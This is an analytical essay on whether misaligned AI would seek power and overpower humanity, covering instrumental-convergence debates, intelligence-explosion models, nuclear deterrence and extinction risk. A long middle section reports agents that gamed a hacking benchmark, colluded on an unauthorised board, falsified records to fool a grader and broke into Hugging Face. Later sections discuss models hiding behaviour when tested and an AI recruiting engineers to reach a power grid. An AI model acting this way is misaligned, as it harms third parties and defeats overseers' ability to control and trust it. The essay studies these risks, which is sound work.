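Dung reasons in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* that because disempowering humanity is useful for many misaligned goals, misaligned AI will try to do it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) denies that this follows. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he writes, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

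Thorstad thinks defenders of the argument treat claims of very different strength as interchangeable. It is easy to show that power would help with a wide range of goals, but harder to show that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue it, since an agent can have several goals and may not sacrifice the others. The argument for catastrophe needs the even stronger claim that such agents would pursue power so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity. Most people want money, but few rob banks. Almost nobody tries to rule the world, and Thorstad suggests that this is partly because most people find the prospect unappealing.

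A misaligned system might not share these scruples, but misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned without being dangerous. Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment that would be serious enough to matter.

He calls one *catastrophic underweighting*. The system counts some kinds of human disempowerment as much less bad than it should. Suppose the AI that runs the power grid could seize permanent control of the government, and that the outages this prevented would be worth 10 points to it. A well-aligned system might subtract a million points for disempowering the public. A system that subtracted only 5 would go ahead, because

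10 − 5 = 5

is better than nothing. But a system that subtracted 1,000 would leave the government alone, because

10 − 1,000 = −990

even though it counted disempowerment as a thousand times less bad than it should. A huge error in a system's values can therefore be harmless if it has little to gain from power.

With *rapid swamping*, the system may count disempowerment as fully as it should but value something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs the harm. Suppose a theorem-proving AI subtracts the full million points for disempowerment and gains one point for each theorem. It could prove 500,000 theorems with its own computers, or 3 million if it took over everybody else's. Taking them would be worth

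2,500,000 − 1,000,000 = 1,500,000

points. If the value of theorems levelled off at 800,000 points in total, however, no number of theorems could justify the takeover. This danger depends on whether the system's appetite has a limit as well as on what it wants.

Thorstad doubts that training would produce either kind of system. He accepts that AI sometimes learns the wrong goal. One program, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, learned to put a bucket over its head. But such examples often involve very simple programs, while language models are trained on text covering nearly everything people know. Russell imagined a superintelligence that was told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gave everyone tumours to test treatments. Thorstad proposed this plan to GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, and it refused for the right moral reasons.

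His test shows that the model could identify what was wrong with the plan, but the dispute is about whether a system would act on that judgement. A model's answer to a question about tumours is weak evidence of what it would do after days of work on a task it couldn't finish honestly.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to establish the tendency mathematically. The best-known result, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, depends on counting options. In a much simplified version, a system can end up either off or running in one of three ways. If we know nothing about its goals, each of these four situations is equally likely to be its favourite, so there is a 75% chance that it prefers to keep running. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that most ways of shuffling an agent's values among the possible situations favour keeping options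 open, and shutdown removes those options.

Thorstad replies with a thought experiment. Replace the off switch with a large virtual world, called Dreamland, where the system can do harmless things such as counting sheep but from which it can never return. If Dreamland contained 30 situations, the same method of counting would give a probability of

30 / 33 ≈ 0.91

that the system's favourite was among them. Anyone who accepts this has found an easy way to make AI safe. Anyone who objects that a clever system would see little difference between one sheep and the next has admitted that the number of options reveals little about what the system will do. That applies to the off switch too.

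Thorstad also objects to treating an agent's values as if they had been assigned to outcomes at random. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it isn't mere luck that he isn't one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do to her would create many more ways of reassigning the numbers that make him wicked, but it wouldn't make him any more likely to be wicked.

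These objections succeed if the theorem is read as a forecast. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, so an agent that wanted only to save the whales would seek it too. They conjecture that capable systems will gather resources at other agents' expense, but they give little argument for it. But the comparison with the old lady assumes that AI training works about as well as a decent upbringing, and developers don't yet know whether it does.

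Bales and colleagues argue that both sides should ask whether power would serve the goals that future systems actually have, which may not be typical of all possible goals. They direct this partly at some critics, such as the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. He found that agents with randomly chosen desires would have only a bias towards certain choices, and he doubts that seeking power is among them. But no developer will choose an AI's desires at random.

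*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies to Gallow without relying on random desires. It argues that an AI with any goal that takes time to achieve would lose something by being shut down early. But the loss may be small. The grid's AI might count early shutdown as a loss of one point and disobeying the ministry as a hundred.

Bales and colleagues also review objections to other parts of the argument. Salib doubts that AI would always want to improve itself, because a system might be unable to control the goals of its improved successor. People face the same alignment problem, and it could deter a cautious AI from improving itself. Müller and Cannon argue that a truly intelligent system would examine its own goals and might not keep an arbitrary one. Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history have threatened millions without examining their goals in this way.

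### Whether an AI would behave like an ideal agent

People in this debate often assume that an advanced AI would maximise *expected utility*. For each available action, such an agent multiplies the value it gives each possible outcome by that outcome's probability, then adds up the results. It chooses the action with the highest total. The usual defence is that other agents can be exploited. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, and will pay £1 to swap any drink for one it prefers. It starts with tea. A trader sells it juice, then coffee, then tea again, and it ends up with the drink it started with and £3 less.

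Adam Bales, who co-wrote the review, examined this defence in a 2025 paper. As Harris summarises it, we could predict an advanced AI's behaviour if three things were true: the AI would avoid exploitation, avoiding exploitation meant maximising expected utility, and we could predict what an agent that maximises expected utility would do. Bales argues that all three are false.

If he's right, nobody can infer from a system's intelligence alone that it will pursue one aim with perfect consistency. That weakens the most confident predictions of takeover. It is less reassuring about actual systems, because agents without perfectly consistent preferences can still do great damage, as many human coup leaders have.

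### When total power is within reach

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) gives the most careful defence of instrumental convergence, but a modest one. He finds "an element of truth" in the claim that agents have reason to seek power. He represents an agent's choices as a tree whose branches end in possible outcomes, and treats the agent's values as random because we don't know them. He also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, although he is sceptical of the exploitation argument for that assumption.

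He also finds that we often can't use instrumental convergence to predict an agent's choices, because we can't tell which option would give it more power without knowing its goals. A system choosing between a fortune and a physics laboratory, for instance, might find either more useful.

The prediction becomes firmer when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Suppose there are ten possible futures and we don't know which one the agent likes best. An option that lets it choose among three of them has a 30% chance of including its favourite. An option that lets it choose among all ten is certain to include its favourite, so no preference among those futures could make a narrower option better.

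The argument that misaligned systems would seek power applies more to a superintelligence than to current AI. A system that could gain only a little extra influence might have little reason to seek it, while one that could gain total control would have a reason to do so whatever its goals. The same system could therefore behave well for years and become dangerous once it had the opportunity to gain far more power.

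But the list of futures has to include every future the agent might care about. A system that objects to seizing power wants a future in which nobody has seized it, and it can't get that by seizing power. Similarly, in Thorstad's bank robbery example, a person who wants to be honest can't become honest by stealing money, however much they steal. Tarsney says it is unclear whether alignment will be hard, and he doesn't defend the whole argument for catastrophe. The remaining disagreement is about whether training gives an AI scruples that hold even when breaking them would help it achieve its other goals, and researchers can begin to investigate that with existing systems.

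### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each exercise, an AI agent must break into a program through one particular flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone.

Two investigators from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another research group, later spent six days at OpenAI. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts, which record individual agents' actions and written reasoning.

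ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the assigned flaw, which makes those exercises unintentionally impossible. Agents given impossible exercises looked for ways to cheat and came across one another in the process. About 1,200 of them began using an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI hadn't intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, though OpenAI had switched off its filters for hacking requests.

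Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any exercise. They could have submitted it and received full marks. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an additional grader would check whether they had used the assigned flaw. They spent the next few days trying to deceive that grader, although OpenAI had no such grader.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. The agents hoped that the company's private files would contain records of earlier ExploitGym runs, which might reveal how the grading worked. METR counted 533 agents that were active during the attack and had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand. More than 90% of them joined in. According to METR, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment, but joined because they thought the research would be widely useful and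 because they were inclined to help their "peers". At least one refused after concluding that the activity was malicious.

### A grade, a story or a drive for power

Seeking a passing grade explains most of what the agents did. METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", more than by stealing answers. One agent with a large budget handed out roughly a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. It sent other agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the exercises. They found none, and it then seems to have stopped pursuing the attack, although its record ends soon afterwards. An agent that valued access for its own sake would have had a reason to continue.

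Another agent had prepared an experiment on the grading process, but cancelled it after estimating that the experiment had less than a 5% chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20% chance of spoiling its own result.

This is still instrumental convergence on a small scale. The agents' goal didn't involve ruling anyone, but access to other people's computers seemed useful for it, so they took it. In Thorstad's terms, they robbed the bank. They had the moral understanding that he found in GPT-4o, but it restrained few of them. They also gave Hugging Face's interests far too little weight, which resembles catastrophic underweighting but is milder. It doesn't follow that they would give as little weight to the disempowerment of humanity.

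Some agents made sacrifices that concern for their own grades doesn't explain. Several that were running out of budget volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own results but would give the others useful information. One reasoned that this would be altruistic. Others pressured agents that had little to lose. An OpenAI researcher told METR that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain situations, which might account for this, but METR didn't investigate how training had shaped the agents.

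Imitation of human writing might account for some of it too. When one agent found the others, it wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board." The agents developed personal mailboxes, assigned owners to projects and announced vetoes, and one apologised for causing confusion. This resembles the internet forums and office correspondence that language models learn from. A model that has also read many stories about hackers, or about machines that band together, might continue such a story in a similar situation.

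METR didn't test this explanation. It fits the agents' tone and their loyalty to one another better than it fits days of technical work directed at one grading system. The two explanations are compatible, because a model could learn both cheating and the way cheaters talk from human writing. Imitation wouldn't make the behaviour harmless, since Hugging Face suffered the same break-in whether or not the agents were acting out a story.

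The best evidence for something more lasting is that the behaviour kept returning. OpenAI's models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. When OpenAI replaced the system an earlier group of agents had been using on 6 July, their messages were erased, but new agents had built another board by 8 July. After the period METR studied, agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed several earlier signs of such behaviour. METR adds that improvised boards have appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents.

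So some of these models have a stable tendency to find one another and get around restrictions. That falls well short of a drive for power, which would also lead them to seek control when it didn't help with the task. But the tendency is still worrying because Bales and colleagues point out that AI systems could gain power through numbers if they cooperated, and these agents began cooperating without anyone telling them to.

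### What the investigators could and couldn't establish

OpenAI's account changed somewhat over the summer. In July the company said the models had acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", without malicious intent, according to Fortune (2026). Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report on the attack, told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. A month later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

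The two descriptions are consistent. OpenAI intended the agents to pass by using the assigned flaw, and when they couldn't pass that way, they tried another. A similar gap between a score and its purpose led an earlier system to steer a boat in circles, but here capable, broadly trained agents pursued the score through another company's computers. This counts against Thorstad's suggestion that such failures occur mostly in very simple systems.

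METR's evidence has serious limits. OpenAI chose the dates under investigation and could remove confidential information from the report, although METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was removed without disclosure. The agreed questions didn't include whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR also acknowledges that it took into account, when drafting the report, the risk that companies might stop inviting outside investigators.

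The investigators had too little time to read all the transcripts, so they relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These AI assistants made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description. The assistant that reported this didn't make clear that the act was malicious and deceptive. METR found no case in which an assistant lied, but couldn't rule it out.

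The agents' written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to what caused their behaviour. It is better evidence than it might have been, because the agents seemed to make no effort to disguise it, apparently assuming that the grader would look at their actions but not their reasoning.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal view, the attack was "a major warning shot" and might be the last one we get. It seems fair to call it a major warning shot. Whether it is the last depends on whether later models become better at hiding such behaviour before developers become better at preventing it.

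### Models that know they are taking a test

Researchers say an AI is *scheming* when it hides its real aims from people while pursuing them. The agents in July came close to this in some respects. At least a fifth of those in METR's transcripts showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7% managed to falsify small parts of it. The attempts METR found were all obvious and small-scale, and the agents' stated reason for falsifying the record was always to deceive the automated grader, never people.

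A wish to deceive a grader is less alarming than a wish to deceive the public, but both kinds of deception use some of the same skills. If people relied on an automated grader to decide whether a model was safe to release, deceiving the grader would have much the same result as deceiving those people directly.

The agents also knew they were taking a test. Bengio and colleagues had warned in February that models were becoming more likely to recognise tests. These agents still behaved badly, because they expected a check on how they had found the answer, not on what they did to outsiders. Recognising a test can therefore bias the result in either direction. A model may behave better and hide a dangerous tendency, as many people assume it will, or it may do something in an exercise that it wouldn't do elsewhere.

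Hidden tendencies are the harder problem. Suppose a scheming model behaves well whenever it recognises a test and badly whenever it doesn't. If it recognises each test with a probability of 90%, its chance of passing 20 independent tests is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

or 12%. If it recognises them 99% of the time, its chance is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

or 82%. Someone who began with a 10% suspicion that the model was scheming, and who knew that an honest model would pass every test, should reduce that suspicion to about 1% in the first case. In the second it should fall only to about 8%. The same perfect record is worth much less once the model is good at spotting tests.

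This limits what optimists can conclude from good behaviour, but it isn't evidence of scheming. Researchers might find such evidence in a model's internal workings, its training history, or its behaviour in situations it can't distinguish from ordinary use.

### Observations that would change minds

According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of such incidents to ask whether the agent would have done something worse under different circumstances and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. Answering both questions would help separate the possible causes, as would some fairly simple experiments in closed simulations.

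| Change to the exercise | If agents want a passing grade | If agents imitate human writing | If agents have a lasting drive for power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every exercise has an honest solution | Break-ins mostly stop | Break-ins continue where the setting resembles a hacking story | Break-ins continue |
| Agents learn that they have passed but keep their access | They stop using it | Their behaviour depends on how the story has gone so far | They keep the access and extend it |
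| Agents can gain more access by accepting a lower grade | They decline | Their choice changes with the wording | They accept |
| Developers train a similar model without stories of hackers or rebellious machines | Little changes | Break-ins become rarer | Little changes |

The offer of more access for a lower grade is probably the most informative, because it distinguishes seeking power as a means from seeking it as an end. But even a clear result would not rule out Tarsney's point that a system with no special liking for power could still seize it if the opportunity were large enough and its scruples weak enough. Researchers would therefore also need to vary how much control they offer, to find out whether agents that refuse a small amount also refuse a large one.

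Thorstad and those who agree with him should become more worried if a broadly trained model took control over people even though it could reach its goal honestly, or if models that clearly understood the harm gave it less weight as the potential gain grew. They should also worry if more capable models behaved like the July agents but hid it better.

The pessimists should worry less if models repeatedly gave up something they had strong reason to want in order to avoid harming people, in situations they couldn't recognise as tests. A trend would be more persuasive than a single result. Thorstad expects AI to learn the wrong goal less often as it becomes more capable and trains on a wider range of situations. Researchers could check this by giving successive models the same impossible exercises and counting how many join an attack. A steady fall from 90%, without training aimed at those exercises,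 would support his view.

They can't include the model that did most of the damage. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the attack and restricted access for research, and METR's investigators never had a chance to question it.

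## Whether superior intelligence would be enough to overpower humanity

OpenAI could shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face because it controlled the machines they ran on. People who predict a takeover expect a far more capable system to escape that kind of control. In their usual account, AI's abilities rise very fast, the leading system or its owner gains a decisive strategic advantage, and human attempts to resist fail. Each step could happen without the next. AI might improve very fast in several countries at once, leaving nobody with a decisive lead. A system that could outwit any government might still depend on power stations that people can switch off.

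### Gorillas and the starting position

Russell's comparison with gorillas suggests that a takeover would be easy, and parts of it are sound. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but this hasn't protected them. They can't oppose a mining licence because they don't understand what it is, and the miners who clear their forest usually have nothing against them. Similarly, people might not recognise what a superintelligence was doing until it had done it.

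But an unarmed person alone in the forest would lose a fight with a gorilla, despite being more intelligent. People dominate gorillas through cooperation and accumulated tools and knowledge. Sienicki and Sienicki treat an AI system's effective power as the product of its cognitive ability and many other things, including its autonomy, its resources, the authority people give it, its coordination with other systems and the controls around it. Gorillas never had any of these to withhold from humans, whereas people own the data centres, factories and bank accounts that an AI would need.

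Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that even an optimal reasoner could lose an unbalanced game. A chess program far better than any human would lose to a decent club player if it started with only its king and pawns. The comparison with gorillas shows that a large gap in intelligence can eventually produce a large gap in power, but whether a new superintelligence could overpower humanity depends on how quickly it could gain the resources and power it lacked, and on how much people had already given it.

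### When improvement feeds on itself

An AI that is good at AI research could help build a better successor, which could build a better one still. Economists often model such feedback with the equation

dA/dt = k × Aʳ

where A is the AI's capability, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and k is a constant. The exponent r measures how strongly present capability speeds up further progress. Each doubling of capability takes 2¹⁻ʳ times as long as the one before. If r is below 1, the feedback fades and progress slows. If r is above 1, progress accelerates, and in the equation capability reaches infinity on a definite date.

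The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year. The last column compares the leader with a rival that follows the same path six months behind.

| r | Each doubling takes | Time to grow a thousandfold | Leader's capability after three years, as a multiple of the rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% longer than the last | About 75 years | 1.2 |
| 1 | The same time | 10 years | 1.4 |
| 1.5 | 29% less than the last | 3 years and 4 months | 4.9 |

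With r at 0.5, the doublings take 12, 17, 24 and 34 months, and so on. With r at 1.5, they take

12 + 8.5 + 6 + 4.2 + … ≈ 41

months altogether, however many there are.

Ord explains where r might come from. Let A measure how efficiently AI uses computing power, so that doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers a company can run on the same chips. Twice as many researchers don't make twice as much progress, because they duplicate one another's work. The number λ, which is at most 1, measures how much the extra researchers help. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and β measures how quickly. Then

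r = 1 + λ − β

so progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, meaning that the extra researchers more than make up for the harder problems. With λ at 0.6 and β at 1.1, r is 0.5. With λ at 0.9 and β at 0.4, it is 1.5. Strictly speaking, this is an explosion in the amount of AI labour. Ord points out that nobody who uses this approach has yet modelled an explosion in intelligence itself, though AI could also do research on becoming more intelligent.

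### Doubts about runaway growth

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but doubts that it would then keep improving at an accelerating rate until it was hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. He points to a 1960 model of population growth, which implied that the human population would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and by 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion.

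Thorstad's evidence that ideas get harder to find is strong. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of 18, and chips kept improving at their usual pace only because the industry used vastly more labour and capital.

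This shows that β is greater than zero, but an explosion is impossible only if β is at least as large as λ. The chip industry had to find and pay its additional researchers, whereas AI that became more efficient would itself provide the additional research labor. Thorstad makes a stronger point when he says that a burst of rapid growth is poor evidence that the growth will last.

Ord has a different reason for doubting the most extreme forecasts. In the equation, every improvement feeds back instantly, but people or AI systems have to design, train and test each successor. Ord calls the length of one round of this the *generation time*. If there is a minimum generation time, only so many rounds fit into any period, so capability can't become infinite by a fixed date, no matter how much each round adds. In a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, computing speed doubles after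 two years, then after one, then after six months, and becomes infinite after four years. That would require the rounds to shrink towards zero length, which Ord thinks is very unlikely because training a model takes months and developing a new way to make chips can take decades.

A minimum generation time prevents capability from becoming infinite in a finite time, but growth could still be fast enough to be dangerous. Suppose r is 1.5, each doubling takes one round, and no round can take less than three months. Capability then grows a thousandfold in 49 months, compared with 40 months without the minimum.

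Ord considers it plausible that progress will speed up as AI takes over the research, settle at a faster but steady rate of growth, and finally level off. It could level off well below the limits of intelligence, for example because developers lack the data to train certain skills. But he warns that even a tenfold speed-up without runaway feedback would fit a decade of progress into each year. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues also quote, similarly think "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade" is likely unless countries agree to slow down.

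### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI systems already do parts of this work. Sienicki and Sienicki describe The AI Scientist, which proposed ideas, ran experiments and drafted papers, and AlphaEvolve, which improved algorithms, including some used to develop AI. People supplied both systems with objectives, computers and means of checking results.

Speeding up one part of research may not speed up the whole by much. Imagine a project in which researchers spend 60% of the time writing code and analysing results, and 40% waiting for computers to finish experiments. If AI makes the researchers' part ten times faster, the project takes

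0.6 / 10 + 0.4 = 0.46

of the original time, so it goes about 2.2 times as fast. Even if their part took no time at all, it would go only 2.5 times as fast. A company whose AI wrote all its code could therefore still be far from an explosion. AI might also shorten the wait, by choosing better experiments or making them cheaper to run, and that would be a more important sign than the share of code it wrote.

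Ord warns that measurements over a short period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because r may change as capability grows. Some popular measures, such as METR's *time horizon*, could also mislead. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. It could rise to infinity if the AI became perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in METR's tests, even if it still couldn't learn on the job or think creatively. Ord suggests requiring companies to report their generation times.

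AI researchers are undecided about whether AI could rapidly accelerate technological progress. The 2023 survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* asked them about the argument that once AI does nearly all research, a feedback loop could make progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median researcher gave the argument a 41–60% chance of being broadly correct, the same range as in 2016. AI changed a great deal in those seven years, so the answers probably reflect general attitudes more than measurements.

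### Turning a lead into dominance

Faster progress makes a lead more valuable. In the table, a rival six months behind stays almost level with the leader if r is 0.5 but has only a fifth of the leader's capability after three years if r is 1.5. Even a fivefold lead in research might not be a decisive strategic advantage. It doesn't produce a fivefold lead in missiles, because the leader still has to build them, and the rival still has its existing army in the meantime.

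Rivals could also steal the leading system. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the policy researcher Miles Brundage expects other countries to stay close behind the United States, limited mainly by how much computing power they have. That limit could matter a great deal, because a country that stole a model but had a tenth of the chips could run only a tenth as many copies.

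Nuclear weapons may be the most important obstacle to military dominance. A country has a second-strike capability if it can still destroy its attacker after a surprise attack. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, treat this capability as central to why the United States and the Soviet Union never went to total war. To dominate a nuclear power by force, the owner of a superintelligence would have to remove this capability, perhaps by locating and destroying the other side's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building an impenetrable missile defence. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* raises the possibility of a "wonder weapon" that gets past cyber defences and disables the enemy's command systems.

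The political scientist James Fearon doubts that such methods would work. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues in the essay *One does not simply dismiss the nuclear revolution* that countries could thwart these methods with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. They also cite him among the sceptics who stress that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production.

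The arithmetic favours Fearon. If a country has ten submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

or 60%. That leaves a 40% chance that at least one survives to retaliate, and one submarine can destroy many cities. At 99% for each submarine, the chance that one survives is still almost 10%. The attacker also can't rehearse. MIRI says that developers have to get superintelligence right on the first critical try, and a general planning to disarm a nuclear power would face the same problem.

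The calculation assumes that the submarines fail independently. An attack on their communications or their missiles' software might disable all ten together, so a wonder weapon would be more worrying than better sonar. But countries also prepare for broken communications. British submarines, for example, carry sealed letters in which the prime minister tells their commanders what to do if the government has been destroyed.

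Fearon's argument is a good reason to doubt that superintelligence would let one country quickly conquer another that has nuclear weapons. Most countries don't have them, however, and a country can lose power without being conquered. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* counts China as near-totally disempowered if the Communist Party has been ousted or the country is no longer a great power. Either could happen through a coup or decades of much slower economic growth, even if China's nuclear arsenal remained intact and unused.

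Nuclear weapons would be even less useful against a misaligned AI. It would have no cities to protect. It would need data centres, but a government could hardly bomb the ones in its own suburbs. If the AI had copies abroad, the government would also have to attack other countries, some of which have nuclear weapons.

Even a mistaken belief that AI has given one side a decisive advantage could lead to disaster. Brundage thinks a government that expected a rival's AI to neutralise its nuclear weapons might feel it had to attack first. The superpowers had decades to work out how to live with nuclear weapons, but the balance of AI power could change within weeks. Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI capabilities the way analysts count planes and missiles, so two countries might both go to war expecting to win.

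### Copying, speed and persuasion

A misaligned system could try to make itself impossible to stop rather than wage open war. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, effective intervention depends on people noticing the dangerous activity, finding its source, having the authority to act, being able to cut it off, and having some way to manage without the system. In July OpenAI was slow to notice what its agents were doing, but it met the other conditions.

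An AI that copied itself would be harder to shut down. If it were running in forty data centres in a dozen countries, it would survive the loss of thirty-nine. The copies could also divide up work, and 100,000 of them, each thinking ten times as fast as a person, could do the thinking of a million people. But every copy needs expensive chips and a lot of electricity, and whoever is billed for them might notice. A few stolen servers would support far fewer copies than a big AI company's data centres, so a system that escaped from its developer might at first be much weaker than one that had stayed.

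Thinking faster helps a great deal in hacking or trading, which take place entirely on computers. It helps much less with building a factory or testing a new material, which take time however quickly the designer thinks. This limits how fast a superintelligence could arm itself, unless it could use equipment that already existed.

It could also get people to do physical work for it. The persuasion experiments found modest effects that mostly faded, but a system that wanted access to a power grid would need only one helpful engineer. Suppose 200 engineers have access, and each has a 1% chance of agreeing to help. If the system could approach all of them safely, it would find at least one helper with probability

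1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

or 87%. Now suppose it approaches them one at a time, and each engineer who refuses has a 10% chance of reporting it. Each approach then has a 1% chance of success and a 9.9% chance of exposure. The chance of finding a helper before anyone reports it is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.099) ≈ 0.09

or 9%. A superintelligence would choose its targets more cleverly and might pose as a colleague or an employer. The engineers' chance of reporting it would still matter enormously, and their managers could improve that chance without knowing anything about AI.

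These defences work best when people still run most institutions. Engineers can't report problems in systems they no longer run, and a country that can't keep its hospitals open without an AI will hesitate to switch it off. If a society had already delegated most of its decisions to AI, a superintelligence arriving there would start with most of the power it would otherwise have to gain.

### Why extinction is harder than disempowerment

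In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which considers three ways AI might help wipe out humanity: facilitating nuclear war, creating and releasing diseases, and deliberately altering the planet's environment. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the researchers concluded that AI was currently unlikely to cause extinction by itself, but could cause great devastation if someone programmed it to do so and gave it access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

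Michael Vermeer, who worked on the RAND study, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war concern him more than AI doom. The contrast is a little misleading, because two of the study's scenarios are a pandemic and a nuclear war. But extinction is a demanding standard. A disease that killed 9,999 of every 10,000 people would be by far the worst disaster in history, and it would still leave about 800,000 survivors, some of them on remote islands.

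Sienicki and Sienicki offer a formula that keeps the different outcomes apart:

p(E) = p(C) × (1 − Q) + p(E without C)

C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe to which AI contributes. E is any of the paper's three permanent losses: extinction, irreversible collapse or disempowerment. Q is the probability of avoiding all three if C happens. The last term covers permanent losses that happen without C, such as gradual disempowerment.

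The paper supplies no numbers, so the following ones are only an example. Imagine 1,000 equally likely futures. AI contributes to a catastrophe in 100 of them, and humanity eventually recovers in 80 of those. In another 30 futures there is no catastrophe, but people gradually and permanently lose their influence. Then

p(E) = 0.10 × (1 − 0.80) + 0.03 = 0.05

or 5%. Suppose that of the 20 catastrophes without recovery, five end in extinction, five in permanent collapse with survivors, and ten in permanent disempowerment. The probability of extinction is then only 0.5%, a tenth of the total. Somebody who showed that extinction was very unlikely would have dealt with only a small part of the danger.

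It would be wrong to calculate Q by multiplying the chances of avoiding each kind of loss. In the example, humanity avoids extinction in 95 of the 100 catastrophes. It keeps or regains civilisation in 90, since extinction ends that too, and keeps or regains its influence in 85. Multiplying these gives

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85 ≈ 0.73

but the right answer is 0.80, because the losses overlap.

Q can also fall when the total risk is falling. Suppose better emergency planning prevents 56 of the 80 recoverable catastrophes and 4 of the 20 permanent ones. Humanity now recovers from 24 of the remaining 40, so Q drops from 80% to 60%, even though the total risk has fallen from 5% to 4.6%.

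Some critics of RAND think it overestimates how hard it would be to cause extinction. A commenter on *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that an AI that had already taken control could kill everyone easily and would be in no hurry. It could order some people to kill others, or give a small group a false reason to build weapons. A sudden plague would not reach survivors on a remote island, but the AI could send a ship every year until it found them.

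This reply explains well how an AI could cause human extinction, but it assumes that the AI has already taken over, which is the hardest part. It also doesn't explain why an AI with nothing left to fear from people would drive them extinct. In the example, if extinction followed some takeovers, part of the risk would shift from disempowerment to extinction, but the total would still be 5%.

### Whether rival systems would protect people

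Several superintelligent systems might check one another, as rival states sometimes do. If one tried to seize power, the others would have reason to stop it, because they could lose the resources they need for their own goals. This works best when no system is far ahead. Rivals that start close together stay close if r is 0.5, but if r is 1.5, a few months' lead may leave the others too weak to resist.

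The systems might also be less independent than they look. Sienicki and Sienicki note that systems built on the same models or data can make the same mistakes. Ord adds that a single misaligned AI doing AI research could deliberately corrupt all later systems. Having systems from five companies would offer little protection if they had all inherited the same hidden goal. The July agents began cooperating without anyone telling them to, but most were copies of one model, so their behavior is weak evidence of how genuine rivals would act.

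Even real rivals may prefer a bargain to a fight. In the late eighteenth century Russia, Prussia and Austria distrusted one another, but in 1772 they agreed to seize parts of Poland. In 1795 they divided what was left, and Poland ceased to exist as a state. Rival superintelligences could similarly settle their differences at humanity's expense.

A balance of power among AI systems would be much safer for humanity if at least one of the strongest systems reliably supported human interests. Centuries of competition between human nations have done little to help gorillas. They have benefited more from people who wanted to save them and had enough influence to create national parks.

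## Whether making AI obedient trades one danger for another

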